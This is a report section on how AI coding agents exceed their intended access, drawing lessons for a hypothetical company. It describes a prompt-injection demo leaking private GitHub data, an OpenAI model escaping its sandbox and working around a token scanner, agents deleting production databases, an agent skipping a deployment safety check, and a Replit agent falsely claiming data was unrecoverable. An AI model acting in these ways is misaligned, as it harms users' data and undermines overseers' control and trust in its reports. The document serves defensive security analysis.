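A classifier can reasonably replace human approval when the user would realistically click through hundreds of prompts otherwise, and when Acme could recover from a dangerous action the classifier missed. Running tests and installing packages in a closed container would meet both conditions. A classifier is a poor substitute when the request is vague or when even one miss would be unacceptable, because even in the company's own tests, it let some dangerous actions through.

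Asking a person to decide when the classifier is unsure doesn't always stop unrequested actions. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. For actions that are never acceptable, the block should be final. Anthropic applies this rule to sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier should never approve it, and a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

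In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. At Acme, that would mean a person approves each release of the shop, even if the classifier has done well on the agent's other work.

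## Incident and vulnerability reports

When AI agents have caused harm, their tools and credentials have often let them read and change much more than anyone intended. Published reports cover both real incidents and vulnerabilities that researchers found before any known harm.

### Private data in a public pull request

The GitHub MCP server is an adapter that gives agents access to GitHub's API. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an agent used it to leak private data. The security company set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one. It planted an instruction in an issue on the public repository, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues there. The agent read the private repositories and copied personal details into a pull request on the public one, including the name of a private project, the user's salary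 and a plan to move to South America.

The user wanted the agent to read issues in one public repository, but the agent could read everything in the account because the server works on the user's account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. This is the same confused deputy problem as in the Acme example, but with a real service. The demonstration didn't rely on a bug in the server, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server.

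A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the leak, because the agent could not have read anything private. A rule against sending private text to public repositories would also have stopped it, if the system had tracked where the text came from. Draft-only changes would not have stopped it, because opening the pull request published the data, and anyone can read a draft in a public repository.

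Claude Desktop, the program used in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. A careful user could have refused. But Invariant Labs notes that many people choose to always allow calls, and usage data from Claude Code suggests that users approve nearly every prompt they see.

Invariant Labs recommends a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sells software that enforces such rules. This rule would have stopped the leak too, but it would also block legitimate work across two repositories, and whoever writes it has to list every tool that can reach a repository. The company demonstrated the leak on its own test account, which shows that the leak was possible but not how often such leaks happen.

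### A repository limit without a check

An adapter can also fail to enforce a limit it is supposed to apply. Anthropic maintains mcp-server-git, a reference server that lets agents work with git repositories on the machine where it runs. Users could start the server with a setting meant to restrict it to one repository. According to MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the server did not check that later tool calls stayed within that repository, so an agent could use any other repository the server could open.

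In one respect, this is worse than having no limit, because a developer who trusted the setting might have run the agent on a machine full of confidential code when she otherwise wouldn't have.

Cyata, a security company, found this flaw and two others. According to The Hacker News (2026), which covered the public disclosure in January 2026, Cyata reported the flaws to the maintainers in June 2025. A different researcher later reported a fourth flaw, described in a GitLab advisory.

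| What the tool did | What it failed to check | Possible effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in a chosen repository | Whether it was the permitted one | The agent reads or changes other repositories | A check on every call, December 2025 |
| Create a repository | Whether the location was allowed | Any folder the server can reach becomes open to its other tools | The maintainers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25 |
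| Compare or switch versions | Whether the arguments were safe to pass to git | The agent overwrites files | Safer handling of arguments, December 2025 |
| Add files to the next commit | Whether the files were inside the repository | A later push sends out private files | A check on the files, version 2026.1.14 |

Each flaw was a failure of complete mediation, since the server accepted a value in a tool call without checking it. The fix for the repository limit works out where a requested path actually leads and confirms that this is inside the permitted repository before running any git operation. The maintainers deleted the tool that created repositories because, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) explains, the server was meant only for existing ones.

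TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reports no known attacks that used Cyata's three flaws. The fix for the repository limit came about six months after Cyata's report. Cyata's chief executive called the server "the one developers are expected to copy", and anyone who copied the code before the fixes will have copied the flaws. Fixing those three flaws did not make the server safe. The fourth became public later, on 26 February 2026, according to OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026).

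A second limit outside the server would have reduced the damage. If Acme ran the server in a container that held only acme/shop, the agent couldn't open any other repositories, even with the same flaws. A test call to a forbidden repository, like those suggested for Acme's own tools, would have shown that the server's own limit didn't work.

### A result posted to the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. One arose when OpenAI tested the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the contest asks participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed the contest's instructions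 instead.

The model's sandbox was supposed to block access to the outside world. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox and opened a public pull request. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task when they met the same restriction.

No attacker was involved. The contest's organisers had written ordinary instructions for participants, which redirected the agent much as a planted instruction would have. OpenAI's two controls against this, an instruction and a sandbox, both failed. Keeping all GitHub credentials away from the model might have added another barrier, but OpenAI doesn't explain which account the model used. As in the Invariant Labs demonstration, limiting the agent to drafts would not have helped.

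OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting submissions cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The harm was probably small because the pull request contained a useful training technique, but a list of customers could have spread just as quickly.

In another case, the same model learned that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to a problem, and tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected an authentication token in the model's first attempt and blocked it. The model then worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. The scanner checked for a recognisable pattern, but not whether the model had permission to use the token. If the token had not given access to the private solutions, getting past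 the scanner would not have helped the model obtain them.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and trained it to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed low in severity.

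One of these missed actions shows the difference between the two scopes. A machine the model had been using disappeared, so it began logging in to the same employee's other machines, which it had access to but no good reason to use. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines and failed. The monitor did not stop the model in either case, so the limits on the model's access determined how far it got.

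### Three deleted databases

Three companies lost production databases (the ones their live services depend on) because an agent could reach them while working on something else. All three eventually recovered their data.

| | SaaStr, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent was working on | A new app on Replit | Another website's move to Amazon's cloud service, AWS | A staging environment, used for testing |
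| How it could reach live data | The development and live versions shared a database | The two websites shared their infrastructure | It had a token with broad permissions |
| What it deleted | Records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The course platform's network, services and database, along with recovery snapshots | The production database and its backups |

#### SaaStr and Replit

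Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an agent. SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been using it for nine days when the agent deleted the database. The agent was supposed to be under a code freeze, and SaaStr had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. Afterwards, the agent wrongly claimed the data could not be restored. According to Fortune (2025), the user recovered it manually, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

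SaaStr had not realised that the preview and live versions of its app used the same database. Permission to experiment on the preview version therefore also let the agent damage the live version. Separate databases, with no agent access to the live database, would have prevented the deletion, which happened despite repeated warnings.

Replit now provides this separation. Its agent can read live data through a read-only copy but cannot modify the production database. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies changes in the database's structure to production. It first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and asks for approval. The approval still matters because a user who doesn't confirm that a column was only renamed will lose its data. Replit can recover a whole production database for seven days after someone removes it by mistake.

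Older apps took longer to protect. On Replit's previous system, copying an app also copied its database address, so both apps used the same data. The company shut down these shared databases only in June 2026.

#### DataTalks.Club

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), is a first-hand account of the second case. He was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS with Terraform, which can create and destroy cloud resources. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude had advised him not to put the site on the same infrastructure as DataTalks.Club, his course platform, but he thought a separate setup wasn't worth the trouble or cost.

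Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to remove. The agent then ran a Terraform command that destroyed the real one.

A separate setup with credentials that couldn't reach the course platform would have prevented the deletion. An approval gate might not have, because Grigorev was expecting a clean-up and a request to remove duplicate resources could have looked right to him. The request would have needed to show that those resources included a database with years of course records. A backup beyond the agent's reach would have made recovery much less uncertain.

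#### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software mainly for car rental companies. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote on X that an agent in the coding program Cursor had deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion threw the business into chaos for 30 hours.

Crane mostly blamed the systems around the agent, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The cloud provider, Railway, let a single API call delete a storage volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so the call deleted them too. Crane was a customer who had just lost his data, which may have affected how he divided the blame, but the missing confirmation and the location of the backups are facts about the service, not the model's reasoning.

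A token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion, and an approval gate at Railway would at least have given somebody the chance to refuse it. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could realistically have intervened once it began. By contrast, OpenAI's monitor would have had an hour to detect the company's model searching for a way out of the sandbox.

Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and broadened its existing policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. If the delay had applied to this call, the agent could still have taken the service offline, but PocketOS could probably have restored it without the long search for its data.

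### Incidents inside Anthropic

In the case of the deleted remote branches in Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server and deleted those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. A tool that could delete only local branches would have prevented this, and archiving the remote branches first would have made the mistake easy to correct.

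Other incidents in the log required different controls. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, which an adapter could have prevented by denying the agent access to the token. Another tried to change the structure of a production database. A third attempted a deployment that failed a safety check, then tried again with an option that skips the check. The deployment service should have enforced the check itself, so that no command option could skip it.

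Anthropic has also described three actions that its classifier blocked, including an attempt to publish a report on a public code-sharing site. A destination allowlist containing only the internal drive where the report belonged would have stopped the attempt without any check of the report's contents.

In the second case, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers that run together) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A tool for granting billing access could have offered only billing roles. Without that limit, an agent that assigns permissions can expand its own access or someone else's.

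### A study of 290 reports

These cases were unusual enough to attract attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers a broader set of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database.

The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

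Among the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved writing to or overwriting files, 39% involved deleting them, and 17% involved leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. A closed container holding only the project, with no other files or secrets, would have prevented most of the harm outside the folder. Damage inside the project would have affected a temporary copy instead of the original.

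Of the reports with enough information about recovery, 40% described total or partial permanent loss, 29% described damage that took substantial effort to recover from, and 31% described damage that was easy to reverse. Agents often did not help people discover the damage. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account, as Replit's agent had done.

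The researchers also counted causes across all 290 reports. Many reports had more than one.

| Cause | Reports | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 | Misunderstanding the goal (76), going beyond the task (50), using a tool incorrectly (27) |
| The model did not follow its user's instructions | 56 | Ignoring them (38), or losing them when a long session was shortened (28) |
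| The model followed a planted instruction | 21 | Instructions in project files, issues or web pages |
| A guardrail failed | 147 | A shell that allowed what other tools refused (77), filters that misjudged a command's effects (52), sandboxes that were too strict or too loose (41) |
| A fixed policy did not suit the task | 130 | Rules that permitted harm, or blocked so much that users turned them off |

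The 77 cases involving the shell support the advice to remove broad tools when adding narrow ones. But the 130 cases of unsuitable policies are a reason not to make every rule stricter. One user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The researchers' own remedy, YoloFS, is a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or reject them. To protect secrets, YoloFS has rules that block access to sensitive files or require the user's permission.

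### What case reports leave out

The 290 reports include 97 about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot. This doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because nobody knows how many sessions produced either number. Let N be the number of sessions with a product, h the share that cause harm, and p the chance that somebody publicly reports the harm. The expected number of reports of harm is then:

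R = N × h × p

The collection contains only reports. If people were equally likely to report harm from either product, the two could have the same rate of harm per session if Claude Code had about three and a half times as many sessions. Different reporting habits could also explain the difference in the number of reports. The total of 290 doesn't show the risk of an ordinary session either, and it includes weaknesses that hadn't caused any known harm.

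Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be reported than others. People notice when an agent wipes a drive, but they may never discover that it sent a password to a stranger. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, most of the cases where the user remained unaware involved credential theft, and security researchers made them public. Planted instructions may therefore cause a larger share of real harm than 21 out of 290 reports suggests.

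Companies have reasons to keep quiet about lost data, and those that publish may choose cases that suit them. Anthropic presented its three blocked actions in an announcement promoting the classifier. Security companies have an incentive to publish striking vulnerabilities, which can attract customers. They also tend to examine popular software, so the four flaws in mcp-server-git don't show that it was less secure than a little-used server that nobody had inspected.

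Successful controls rarely produce a report. If Acme's adapter refuses a request to read acme/payments, the agent may continue with its task, and no one outside the company will hear about it. The study reports 147 guardrail failures but no count of the times guardrails worked. A case report also cannot prove that a missing control would have prevented the harm, because the agent might have tried another route, as OpenAI's model did.

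Acme can get better evidence about its own agents because every change they make outside the sandbox goes through its adapter. It could record every permitted and refused call and have someone review a random sample of each. The permitted calls would help Acme estimate how often harm gets through, and the refused calls would show how often the limits block something dangerous rather than harmless work.
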